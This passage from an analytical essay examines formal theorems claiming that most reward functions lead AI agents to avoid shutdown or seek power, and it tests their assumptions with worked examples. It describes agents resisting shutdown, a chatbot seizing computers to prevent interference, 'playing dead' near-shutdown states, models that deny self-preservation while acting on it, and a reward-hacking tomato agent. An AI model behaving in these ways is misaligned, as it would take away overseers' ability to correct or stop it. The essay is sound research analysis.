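Rewards can instead be attached to final screens, with the agent maximising the reward of the screen it ends on. Suppose each fatal move leads to its own death screen and a surviving player can reach any of 36 others. In 36 out of 40 cases, the highest reward is then on a screen that requires survival, so 90 per cent of reward arrangements favour going down the ladder.

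| Rewards attach to | Favour survival | Favour death |
|---|---|---|
| Opening moves | 20% | 80% |
| Final screens | 90% | 10% |

Both counts are correct, but for different procedures. Permuting the rewards of moves can redirect an agent that cares about the moves themselves. But an agent that cares where it ends up will go down the ladder under most rewards, so permuting its rewards mainly changes what it does afterwards.

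Turner and Tadepalli include retargetability over actions in a list of situations where their results are not concerning or don't apply. They write that it seems less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, "but also less practically useful". This is often a reasonable basis for choosing outcomes, since people usually train agents to achieve results. But it depends on what developers want, which no one could infer from the rules of the game alone.

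### Rewards built from features

Developers usually base rewards on a few observable features, as in the version of Montezuma's Revenge where only four kinds of item have value. Turner later examined what happens to his results when a state's reward is a weighted sum of such features. He permuted the feature weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

In his first example, an average-optimal agent stands in the middle of a small grid. It can settle in either of two states if it goes left and any of three if it goes right. When each state has its own reward, the three states on the right contain only one whole copy of the two on the left, so the guaranteed share for going right is 1/2.

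Now suppose that the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The left side has a triangle, and the right side has a circle and a star. If the triangle's weight is highest, swapping it with the circle's or the star's weight makes going right optimal. The right side now contains two copies of the left, so the guaranteed share increases from 1/2 to 2/3.

Features can also remove the majority. In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's coordinates on the grid. Going left takes the agent to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If each state had its own reward, the two sides would be mirror images and every orbit would be evenly split. With coordinates as features, the results are unanimous but depend on the orbit:

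| Weights on the two coordinates | Better direction | After swapping the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Right | Right |
| −2 and −1 | Left | Left |

A permutation can swap the two weights but can't change their signs, so it can't turn an agent that prefers high coordinates into one that prefers low ones. Neither preference is the more common one in every orbit, so the theorems don't show which preference most weights produce.

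Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them. The shape example meets this condition because swapping the triangle and star states has the same effect on features as swapping "triangle" and "star". The coordinate example fails it, since no swap of the two features exchanges left with right.

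The signs of the weights matter in more realistic cases too. Turner considers the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If at least one weight is positive, he expects training to produce an agent that gathers as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive. Permuting the weights always leaves at least one positive, so this conclusion holds for every permutation rather than only for most. If all the weights are negative, he expects the agent to throw its resources away and then be indifferent to losing. These are informal predictions about training, and Turner concedes that we could have made them without the theorems.

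Very coarse features make the count even. If a reward depends only on whether the agent is on or off, each side has one feature, no matter how many states that feature covers. Turner notes that such features can turn a majority of 1,000 to 1 or more over states into an even split. Rewards built from features are closer to what developers write, but the choice of features can strengthen, weaken or remove the majority.

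### Goals about whole histories

A goal can also depend on everything that happens along the way. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to live or die, then presses one of two buttons at each of the next ten steps. If it is alive, each button produces a different screen. If it is dead, it can still press the buttons, but it sees the same death screen every time. The number of ways to live or die depends on what the agent's utility attaches to:

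| Utility attaches to | Ways to live | Ways to die |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence of actions and screens | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The sequence of screens | 1,024 | 1 |
| The last screen | 2 | 1 |

If utility depends on both actions and observations, each history in which the agent lives can be paired with one in which it presses the same buttons but dies. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns any utility function that favours living into one that favours dying, so neither outcome has a majority. If utility depends only on observations, all the histories in which the agent dies merge into one, and survival has a majority of 1,024 to 1. If utility depends only on the last screen, most of the histories in which the agent lives merge too, and the majority falls to 2 to 1. Turner describes instrumental convergence as non-existent for goals about actions and observations, strong for goals about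 observations alone, and moderate for goals about states.

This table is an extreme case of merging and splitting. The critic who disputed several of Turner's examples used the same idea against the state-based theorems. The critic suggested taking any environment with a constant set of actions and adding a log of all past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, but with it every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so all states have the same POWER under IID rewards. The critic thought it absurd that such a log could make the instrumental convergence thesis inapplicable.

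Turner agreed with the mathematics. He replied that the original reward functions still exist in the enlarged environment, as the ones that ignore the log, and still tend to favour survival. But most reward functions now depend on the log, and such a function can easily reward any sequence of actions, including a fatal one. The critic answered that the log might be a tiny part of a huge environment, no more special than a security camera's recording. Turner replied that, unlike a camera, the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A camera would have no further choices to record.

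Turner's reply explains why the count changes, but it also shows that someone has to exclude goals about the log. He thought people's goals for agents are usually structured enough to exclude them, and suggested that a simplicity prior might capture that structure. With such a prior, the result would depend on a claim about which goals are likely, as well as on permutations.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

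Two reward functions can assign different rewards and still make the same behaviour optimal. A sensible count should not depend on which one we write down.

Orbits pass this test for rescaling and shifting. If we multiply all rewards by a positive number a and add a constant b, every policy's value is multiplied by a and shifted by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. It makes no difference whether we permute the rewards before or after this change:

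φ·(aR + b) = a(φ·R) + b.

For example, doubling the rewards 10, 5 and 0 and adding 3 gives 23, 13 and 3. Each arrangement of the new rewards favours the same action as the matching arrangement of the old ones, so the count stays at four to two.

Orbits fail the test for potential-based shaping, a standard technique for making rewards easier to learn from. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

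γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Along any path, each potential is subtracted at one step after being added, discounted, at the step before. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every policy, so shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

In the three-outcome example with γ = 1/2, we can choose potentials that produce another reward function over states:

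| State | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A (shutdown) | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| W (waiting) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, shutting down yields a discounted total of 1 and staying on yields 0. With the shaped rewards, the totals are −1 and −2. Shutting down is better by 1 in both cases. But the two functions belong to different orbits, and the majorities in those orbits go opposite ways:

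| Orbit of | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rewards | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The shaped rewards | 7 | 9 | 4 |

Shaping gives the waiting state a reward of −4 because of its position between the start and the outcomes. If a permutation moves that reward to another state, it no longer cancels out.

The reversal is possible because Proposition 6.9, the result for all discount rates, doesn't apply to this environment. Where a theorem does apply, it guarantees that no orbit has a majority the other way, including the orbit of the shaped function. Shaping can then change the size of the majority but can't reverse it. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the fraction of a single reward function's orbit that favours an option as a fact about the goal, because that fraction depends partly on how we write the goal down.

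### Does the agent's design settle the matter?

Turner argues that the list of states is not arbitrary. An agent's designers decide what it receives as input, such as camera images or game screens, and what its outputs do, such as moving a motor. The environment then determines which input follows which output. If the next input depends only on the current input and action, these facts define an MDP, including its states.

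Turner illustrates this with Pac-Man. A sceptic could say that death by the red ghost is five googolplex different final states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He accepts that if the agent could choose among that many deaths, most reward functions would favour dying immediately. But the sceptic's claim is about how a particular program represents the game, and we can check the program and see that the claim is false.

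This rules out splits that exist only in an observer's description. If the robot's program has one shutdown state and ignores the indicator lights, an observer can't make most reward functions favor shutdown by counting each pattern of lights as a separate state.

Another participant in the online discussion objected that designers are free to choose the interface. A designer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the start, death and living happily ever after. Equal numbers of reward functions would then favor death and survival. The participant also suggested that designers want an interface detailed enough for the agent to perform well but not so detailed that it becomes unwieldy. Reasonable compromises may mostly resemble one another, which would partly answer the objection. Turner said he was not claiming that there is a single correct architecture. To predict what agents will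 do, he would combine the facts about the environment with our beliefs about which architectures people will build and which reward functions they will use with each.

A sales chatbot example shows how much the count can depend on the interface. Turner's critic described a chatbot whose state is all the text so far. It can always add another message, even after the customer has left, and each message leads to a different state. Turner agreed that most reward functions over such states favour no particular kind of message. The critic then changed the example so that the state recorded the position of every atom on Earth and the reward was the amount the customer paid. A capable chatbot might now send messages that let it seize computers and prevent interference. Turner replied that this was one reward function that might favour taking control, and asked why most would. They never settled that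 question, partly because they had different models in mind.

Shutdown is a harder case for this defence than Pac-Man. A program that plays Pac-Man usually keeps running after the character dies, so its designers can include a "game over" screen among its inputs. A real agent that someone switches off receives no further input, so its interface doesn't determine whether being off is one state or many, or whether a goal can distinguish between ways of being off. The critic raised a version of this problem by asking what the transition rule looks like when the computer running the agent is down, and Turner agreed that this complicates matters.

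Turner's defence also doesn't settle which differences between states a goal responds to. A screen is an input, but few people would write a reward that treats every screen separately, and Turner said that his point about interfaces did not cover how people express rewards in practice. The features example shows that the choice of features can matter as much as the list of states. Two agents with the same cameras and motors could have goals that depend on different features, and the theorems could guarantee a two-thirds majority for one agent and no majority for the other.

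## Counting only the goals that fit the training rewards

Training gives some evidence about an agent's goal, because it rules out goals that would have made the agent behave differently. A developer who has trained a robot to carry boxes knows that its goal is not to avoid those boxes. A full orbit includes the goals that training rules out and gives them the same weight as the rest. Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only the goals that remain possible after training, and ask what most of them favour in a situation the agent has never met.

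### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. A function in the set need not match the rewards the developer used.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent receives a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the training rewards. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

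Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal from the set, each with equal probability. The set is infinite, so "equal probability" needs a definition, which they don't give. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests allowing only a finite number of reward levels within some bounds. Permutations only rearrange these levels, so a majority in every orbit becomes a probability of more than one half.

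The proof relies on both optimality and training-compatibility, although *The Veto Variable* describes the result as moving the idealisation from the first to the second. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new situation too.

### Shutdown in a new situation

The agent arrives in an unvisited state N. One action there is certain to shut it down, which takes it to a terminal state A that it also never visited in training. The theorem has four further conditions:

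- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent cannot get from N to any state it visited in training.
- From N, the agent can be certain of reaching at least one recurrent state, meaning a state to which some policy is sure to return.
- The discount rate γ is high enough for the discounted number of visits to that recurrent state, V, to exceed 1.

If the agent can move to the recurrent state in one step and stay there, V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If getting there takes two steps, V is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above 1/2.

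Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier examples the agent collected it forever. Suppose shutdown, state A, is optimal under a reward function R, and let B be a recurrent state that meets the conditions. Going to B and revisiting it is worth at least V × R(B), since nothing along the way has a negative reward. Shutdown is worth R(A), so R(A) ≥ V × R(B). Because V exceeds 1, R(A) must be higher than R(B), unless both are zero and the agent is indifferent. If we swap the two rewards, staying on becomes strictly better, because it is worth at least V × R(A) and shutting down is worth only R(B).

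Each recurrent state that meets the conditions provides one such swap. Different swaps put the high reward in different states, so they never produce the same reward function. With n such states, the agent is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown, and, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in every orbit favour avoiding shutdown. As γ approaches 1, n rises to the number of recurrent states the agent can reach.

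The proof depends on counting the shutdown reward only once. Suppose instead that the agent collects the reward forever once it reaches shutdown state A or state B, and that γ is 0.9. A has a reward of 9.5. B has a reward of 10 but is two steps away, through a state with no reward. Shutting down is then worth 95 and going to B is worth 90. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown more attractive, because shutting down is now worth 100 and going to B is worth 85.5.

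### A count with the training rewards fixed

Suppose a robot's training site offered two activities, carrying boxes and standing in a corridor. The robot tried both and learned to carry boxes. It then arrives at a new site, where it can shut down (A), sort parcels (B) or sweep floors (C). Each option is one step away, the robot can continue with B or C forever, and γ is 0.9. We keep the rewards for boxes and the corridor fixed, and assign 100, 5 and 0 to the three unseen outcomes in every possible order.

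| R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Value of shutting down | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Four of the six arrangements favour staying on, exactly the 2/3 that the theorem guarantees when n is 2. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, all six would favour it, because getting 10 once is worth less than getting 5 at every step.

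The rewards for boxes and the corridor don't affect this table. Training has ruled out every reward function that ranks the corridor above the boxes, but it has removed the same proportion from each side of the count, so the ratio is unchanged. No amount of further training at the old site would change it.

### When training bears on the choice

The count changes if the robot's training involved A, B or C. Let X stand for carrying boxes, and assign the rewards 8,000, 400, 20 and 1 to X, A, B and C in every possible order. These rewards are far enough apart that, at γ = 0.9, the agent always prefers the state with the higher reward, even though shutdown gives its reward only once. The reward for X can now change too, as long as the robot's behavior in training remains optimal. The counts below follow from the definitions and do not appear in the paper.

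| What the robot did in training | Compatible arrangements | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried boxes, with no alternative | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Shut down when it could have carried boxes | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Carried boxes when it could have shut down | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Carried boxes when it could have gone to B or C | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A single choice of shutdown over work in training is enough to remove the majority for staying on. If the robot had shut down when it could have done any of k different jobs, the share of compatible arrangements that favour shutdown at the new site would be (k + 1)/(k + 3), which is half for one job and about 90 per cent for 18. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. If the robot had instead kept working when it could have shut down, the majority for staying on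 would grow from 2:1 to 5:1.

The last row shows a gap in the proof. Suppose the robot never tried B or C in training, although it could have reached both from the training site. All the conditions above hold, yet the count is even. Krakovna and Kramar argue that permuting the rewards of unvisited states can't take a function out of the training-compatible set, because it doesn't change the rewards the agent received. But the set also depends on which options the agent could have taken and didn't. If the robot carried boxes when it could have sorted parcels, a function that ranks sorting parcels above carrying boxes is not compatible with its training. The step is valid if the agent could not have reached the unvisited states from the visited ones. CoinRun meets this condition, since the coin doesn't move during a level.

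Outcomes that only resemble shutdown do not change the formal count. Suppose the robot shut down on request at 18 training sites, and the model has a separate state for being off at each site. Being off at the new site is then another unvisited state, which can have any reward, so the ratio stays at two to one in favour of staying on. If being off is the same outcome everywhere under the robot's goal, the 90 per cent figure for shutdown applies instead.

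### Whether unseen states can trade rewards freely

Thorstad calls the assumption of equal chances "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and finds it implausible. He imagines a person who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person walks away. Listing other things the person could do, such as using the snake to scare children, hardly lowers the chance of walking away, but under the equal-chances assumption every added option would lower it. Thorstad argues that current AI models also generalise from experience, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour one in a new situation, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

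He accepts that models sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations, and that developers might do well to include more shutdown requests in training. But the theorem provides no evidence about how much real shutdown requests differ from the situations in a model's training.

CoinRun supports Thorstad's objection. The formal set contains goals that reward the coin in training levels and anything else in new ones, such as standing still at the start. An agent that drew its goal uniformly from this set would have no particular reason to run to the end of a new level. The real agent did run to the end, so its behaviour carried over from the training levels.

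Turner made a similar argument online about a simulated mouse that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Turner predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to head for that corner and search harder for cheese once there, and it did. Most reward functions compatible with its training would have sent it elsewhere. Krakovna accepted that the set of training-compatible reward functions doesn't predict how a network generalises, but maintained that it can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown. Many ways of generalising might share that tendency. But the figure of n/(n + 1) depends on the same equal weighting that failed to predict the mouse's behaviour, so it needs separate support.

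In another online discussion, a critic doubted that the theorem would hold if a neural network of fixed size computed the rewards, because such a network can't represent every possible assignment of rewards to states. Another participant replied that the swap needs only inputs the network didn't see in training. If the inputs are images, unseen ones are easy to find, because any training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of pixels. The critic agreed that a similar theorem might hold, but pointed out that the existing one treats each state's reward as a separate number.

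The reply shows that training leaves many inputs unvisited, but not that their rewards can change independently. A network applies the same weights to every image, so raising the reward for one unseen image will usually affect similar images too, including some from training. Even if a network can represent both the original goal and the swapped one, training may be far more likely to produce one than the other. The critic also made this point, and called such a preference an inductive bias. By the n/k bound, n recurrent states guarantee a majority for staying on only if the bias makes each goal that favours shutdown less than n times as probable as its swapped partners.

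An inductive bias could also favour staying on. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is natural to treat an intrinsic aversion to power-seeking as just as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it. Training could make either one more likely. He leaves open the possibility that AI agents will predictably have values that disincline them to seek power.

### Reasoning from closeness to known behaviour

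An alternative to counting possible goals is to start from an agent known to shut down and ask how much its surroundings can change before it stops doing so. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves two results of this kind. They don't contradict the counting theorem, because they require the new situation to be close to the old one, while the theorem requires it to be cut off from training. If an average-optimal agent shuts down because A has a reward of 10 and the best alternative has 5, changing each reward by less than 2.5 can't alter its choice. Moving the 10 from A to B can, but that is a large change.

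Their first result concerns near-optimal agents whose reward function is known. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in one environment shuts down within N steps on average. Then there is some distance δ such that, in any environment less than δ from the first, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. This holds only if every other state is more than √δ from the shutdown state.

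The last condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They construct a state almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of escaping at each step. An optimal agent will wait in this state and eventually leave, however small the change to the environment. In their construction, every route that used to lead to shutdown leads to this near-shutdown state instead, so no policy can reach real shutdown. A developer who relied on the theorem would have to check that the off switch works in the new environment.

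The first result doesn't address goal misgeneralisation, because it assumes we know which reward function the agent optimises. The second avoids goals altogether. It takes a fixed policy, such as a large language model, and represents each input by its embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes from it. The policy's output must not change too fast as the embedding changes. Under a small enough change, the probability of eventually shutting down then falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

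1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between states from which the agent may still shut down. If the agent has the same chance p of shutting down at every step, λ is 1 − p and 1/(1 − λ) is the average time to shutdown. With one shutdown state and an average of 10 steps, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by less than 0.11. With an average of 100 steps, the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The measure of size also adds up changes across all states, which makes it large for a language model.

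A later result, in *SPoRt* (2025), compares policies instead of environments and isn't specific to shutdown. It bounds the probability of a sequence of states under a new policy by its probability under a known one, multiplied by a ratio for each step. If each ratio is 1.1, a ten-step failure can become at most 2.6 times as probable. Over 100 steps the factor is almost 13,800, so even a very rare failure could become likely without violating the bound.

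Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for realistic changes and that their definition of safety is narrow. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down later. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down at each step, whatever it does, counts as shutting down within 1,000 steps on average. They also expect the approach to become harder to apply as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use. Its embeddings of the two will then be further apart, which weakens the guarantee. Developers can measure directly whether that distance is growing.

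## What the theorems leave unproven about real agents

Even if most reward functions favour staying on, we also need the first three premises below to conclude that a particular agent will stay on, and the fourth to conclude that it threatens people.

1. The agent is about as likely to have one reward function in an orbit as another.
2. Training on a reward function produces an agent that pursues it, or at least one whose choices change when the rewards change places.
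3. The agent and its environment meet the conditions in the proofs.
4. An agent that keeps its options open does so at people's expense.

### Designers choose rewards

In an online discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's results, one participant described a game that lasts up to a million steps. At each step, the agent can end the game or continue. There are a million possible reward functions, one for each step. Each gives a reward of 1 for ending the game at its step and 0 for ending it at any other. At step 436, only one function makes it strictly better to stop, while 999,564 make it strictly better to continue. The other 435 are indifferent because their step has already passed.

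But a developer who wants an agent that stops at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. The participant concluded that the theorems are no real barrier to training such an agent, because developers specify a reward function rather than drawing one at random. The size of the majority is also a poor measure of how hard the agent is to train. Picking one step out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which the developer supplies by typing the step's number.

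The participant made the same point about a room with a few extra atoms, which has vastly more possible states than the same room without them. Nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer the room for that reason. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. This makes settings that people like more probable, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour a family of outcomes because it has more members.

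Counting does predict behaviour when someone actually assigns values at random. A reader of Turner's 2021 post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* described a chess experiment by Beal and Smith, whose program looked several moves ahead but gave random scores to the positions it found there. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat versions that looked less far, because they tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more legal moves later. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score, so the program tended to choose such branches even though it was far from an optimal player.

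Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so what it would have done with permuted values doesn't affect its choice. He gives the example of an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down, even though 1,210 of the 1,680 permuted versions of its reward function favour staying on for an average-optimal agent. Another 321 favour shutdown and 149 are ties.

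An agent's uncertainty about its own rewards doesn't make the permutations relevant to it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that an uncertain agent maximises its expected reward, which already takes the uncertainty into account. He thinks the number of permutations that favour power-seeking is relevant only if the agent could easily have had one of those other reward functions, for example if its designers had made slightly different choices.

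He doubts that this is generally true. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He finds it implausible that different parents and a different upbringing could easily have swapped these values. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options would rank a crime highest. But, as in his albino snake example, the extra options would hardly change the odds that he would favour a crime.

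The example is persuasive because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. We know less about AI training, and Thorstad acknowledges that his claim is hard to assess in a model that doesn't represent training. But he thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence of moral understanding in current systems, he reports a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research.

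A conversation with a model is weak evidence about what it would do. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn to imitate safe language rather than safe logic, so they can deny wanting to preserve themselves and still act to do so.

Defenders of counting can reply that it is a reasonable starting point when we have no other information, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that we do have some information about designers. They also point out that we may know the environment without knowing every detail of the rewards, such as any shaping. Someone who knows nothing about the designers could sensibly start by weighting reward functions equally, but should adjust the weights after learning how the designers work.

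Designers also make mistakes, but these don't look like random permutations. Thorstad cites, for example, an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Its reward function approximated the intended one well except when the agent couldn't see. A random permutation of the intended rewards would usually be wrong in most situations, so developers would be much more likely to notice it in testing. To estimate how often design errors lead to shutdown avoidance, we would need to study the errors designers actually make.

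None of the four senses of "most" fully supplies this premise. The IID sense assumes that rewards are drawn at random, and orbit counts give equal weight to functions that designers don't treat equally. A large n-fold majority can still hold if the weights are somewhat uneven, but not if a designer picks out a single function. The count over training-compatible goals comes closer because it accounts for the designers' choice of training, but weighting the remaining goals equally still needs a justification.

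### What training on a reward produces

Turner now rejects the practical relevance of his early results. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) His main reason is that the post treats reward functions as goals. He also points out that real policies are not optimal, and that in practice reward usually just updates the network during training.

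Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, have the network try various actions, then adjust its parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward function is part of the training program, and the finished network need not contain a copy of it. If a developer swapped the reward for shutdown with the reward for parcel sorting after training, the robot would behave as before. Swapping them before training might produce a different robot, but its behaviour would also depend on which actions it tried and how the updates changed what it did in other situations.

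The link between permutations and behaviour in the theorems about optimal policies does not necessarily hold for trained networks. An optimal policy responds to a swap of rewards by definition, but a trained network responds only if the swap changes what it learns. The count over training-compatible goals has the same weakness, because it relies on the assumption that the agent learns a reward function and then acts optimally for it.

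Turner says in his warning that the retargetability paper moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. The paper's argument requires the training process to be retargetable, but the trained agent doesn't have to want reward or even have a goal.

Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a simple bandit learner. For advanced systems, they offer an argument they label speculation. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions. Thorstad replies that this conclusion goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument of its own.

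Whether training is retargetable can depend on how the network behaved beforehand. Suppose a model shuts down on request with probability 0.9, and further training on a reward function that ranks another outcome first lowers this to 0.6. The model is then more likely to shut down than stay on under all six arrangements of the rewards 10, 5 and 0. If the same training, with the same environment and rewards, instead lowers the probability to 0.2, the model is more likely to stay on under four of the six arrangements and to shut down under the other two.

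Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem: arguments of this kind treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough to fit a simple reinforcement learning model. This objection only partly succeeds against the theorems, because neither an MDP nor a reward function restricts how the agent thinks. An optimal policy could come from sophisticated moral reasoning. The objection is stronger against giving each state its own reward, since a thoughtful agent may value many outcomes equally, as in Dreamland.

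### Finite worlds, full observation and exact optimality

The original theorems also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the whole state, and that it acts exactly optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they don't prove this. The retargetability results relax some of these assumptions:

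| Assumption about optimal policies | What retargetability changes |
|---|---|
| The agent acts optimally | The agent can act suboptimally, but its decision procedure must be retargetable |
| The agent observes the whole state | The general theorem doesn't require this |
| The environment is finite | The general theorem doesn't require this, but Turner and Tadepalli don't know how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states |
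| The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one | The general theorem requires suitable permutations of the parameter, and copies are one way to obtain them |

Turner had already shown in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* that the theorems don't require full observation. The agent in his example sees the world through a webcam and assigns a utility to each complete sequence of images. It can compare its options by how probable each one makes these sequences, without knowing everything about the world. The theorems apply as long as the number of possible sequences is finite and the options have the right symmetries.

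The proofs rely on options that are uniquely best for some goal, and Turner says it isn't clear how to define these when there are infinitely many options. He suggests that the finite case may be enough, because a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes. This is plausible for an agent that plans explicitly, but we would still need to know which finite list of outcomes to use.

The theorems for optimal agents don't automatically extend to nearly optimal ones. Suppose an agent shuts down whenever the reward for doing so is within 3 of the best available, so it never falls more than 3 short of the optimum. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, it shuts down in two of the six arrangements, like an optimal agent. But with rewards of 10, 9 and 8, it shuts down in all six, so permuting the rewards never changes its choice and it isn't retargetable. In the same post, Turner says he can extend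 the theorems to nearly optimal agents, but that the permitted shortfall may be extremely small.

A limited agent may also find different options powerful. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it would be wrong to say that a player has the power to win with high probability. In their formal example, an agent can go left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two final outcomes. On the right, there are three outcomes, but two of them each require a single action out of 10^(10^10), and all the other actions lead to the third. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 1, the POWER of each side depends on what the agent has discovered:

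| What the agent knows | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of every action | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

An optimal agent gains more POWER by going right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the rare actions and can do better on average by going left. So to predict what a real agent would treat as a way to gain power, we need to know both what is possible in its environment and what it can discover.

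### Keeping options open and taking control

Even if all these gaps were closed and we knew that an agent would avoid shutdown, it wouldn't follow that the agent would try to disempower people. That conclusion needs a further claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that agents would pursue those things to some extent. For example, Thorstad likes to receive his salary every month, but like most people he doesn't want to rule the world.

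He thinks shutdown avoidance belongs to a different part of the argument. A theorem about shutdown can help explain why switching off an AI system that is trying to take over might not work, but it doesn't show that the system would try to take over in the first place. Turner and colleagues use their results to make the first point when they warn that designers might be unable to deactivate a misbehaving agent. That would be a serious problem even if the agent didn't seek more power, because its designers could no longer correct their mistakes.

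In the original paper, Turner and colleagues connect shutdown avoidance to conflict with people only through a conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. In his post, Turner adds that the theorems don't necessarily show that money or social influence is useful for most goals, although he expects researchers to eventually explain both in terms of formal power.

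One defense of the conjecture that Thorstad considers is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will need resources, and will want to stop people from using theirs to remove its options. He cites Gallow's reply that disempowering people may also remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options from a bias towards maximizing the chance that they remain. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

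POWER only measures how well an agent can expect to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. This undermines the other defence, that agents that seek POWER are by definition seeking power. If an agent values shutdown most, shutting down can be its most POWER-seeking action. Shutting down wouldn't give the agent illegitimate control over people, prevent them from living well or take away their influence over the future, which are three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes.

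A small example shows what else the conjecture requires. Suppose an average-optimal robot can shut down, work with people or seize control of its building, and can't change course afterwards. Shutdown leads to one final outcome and seizing control to eight, and all the rewards are different. The result depends on how many outcomes are available to a robot that works with people:

| Outcomes available by working with people | Best to work with people | Best to seize control | Best to shut down |
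|---|---|---|---|
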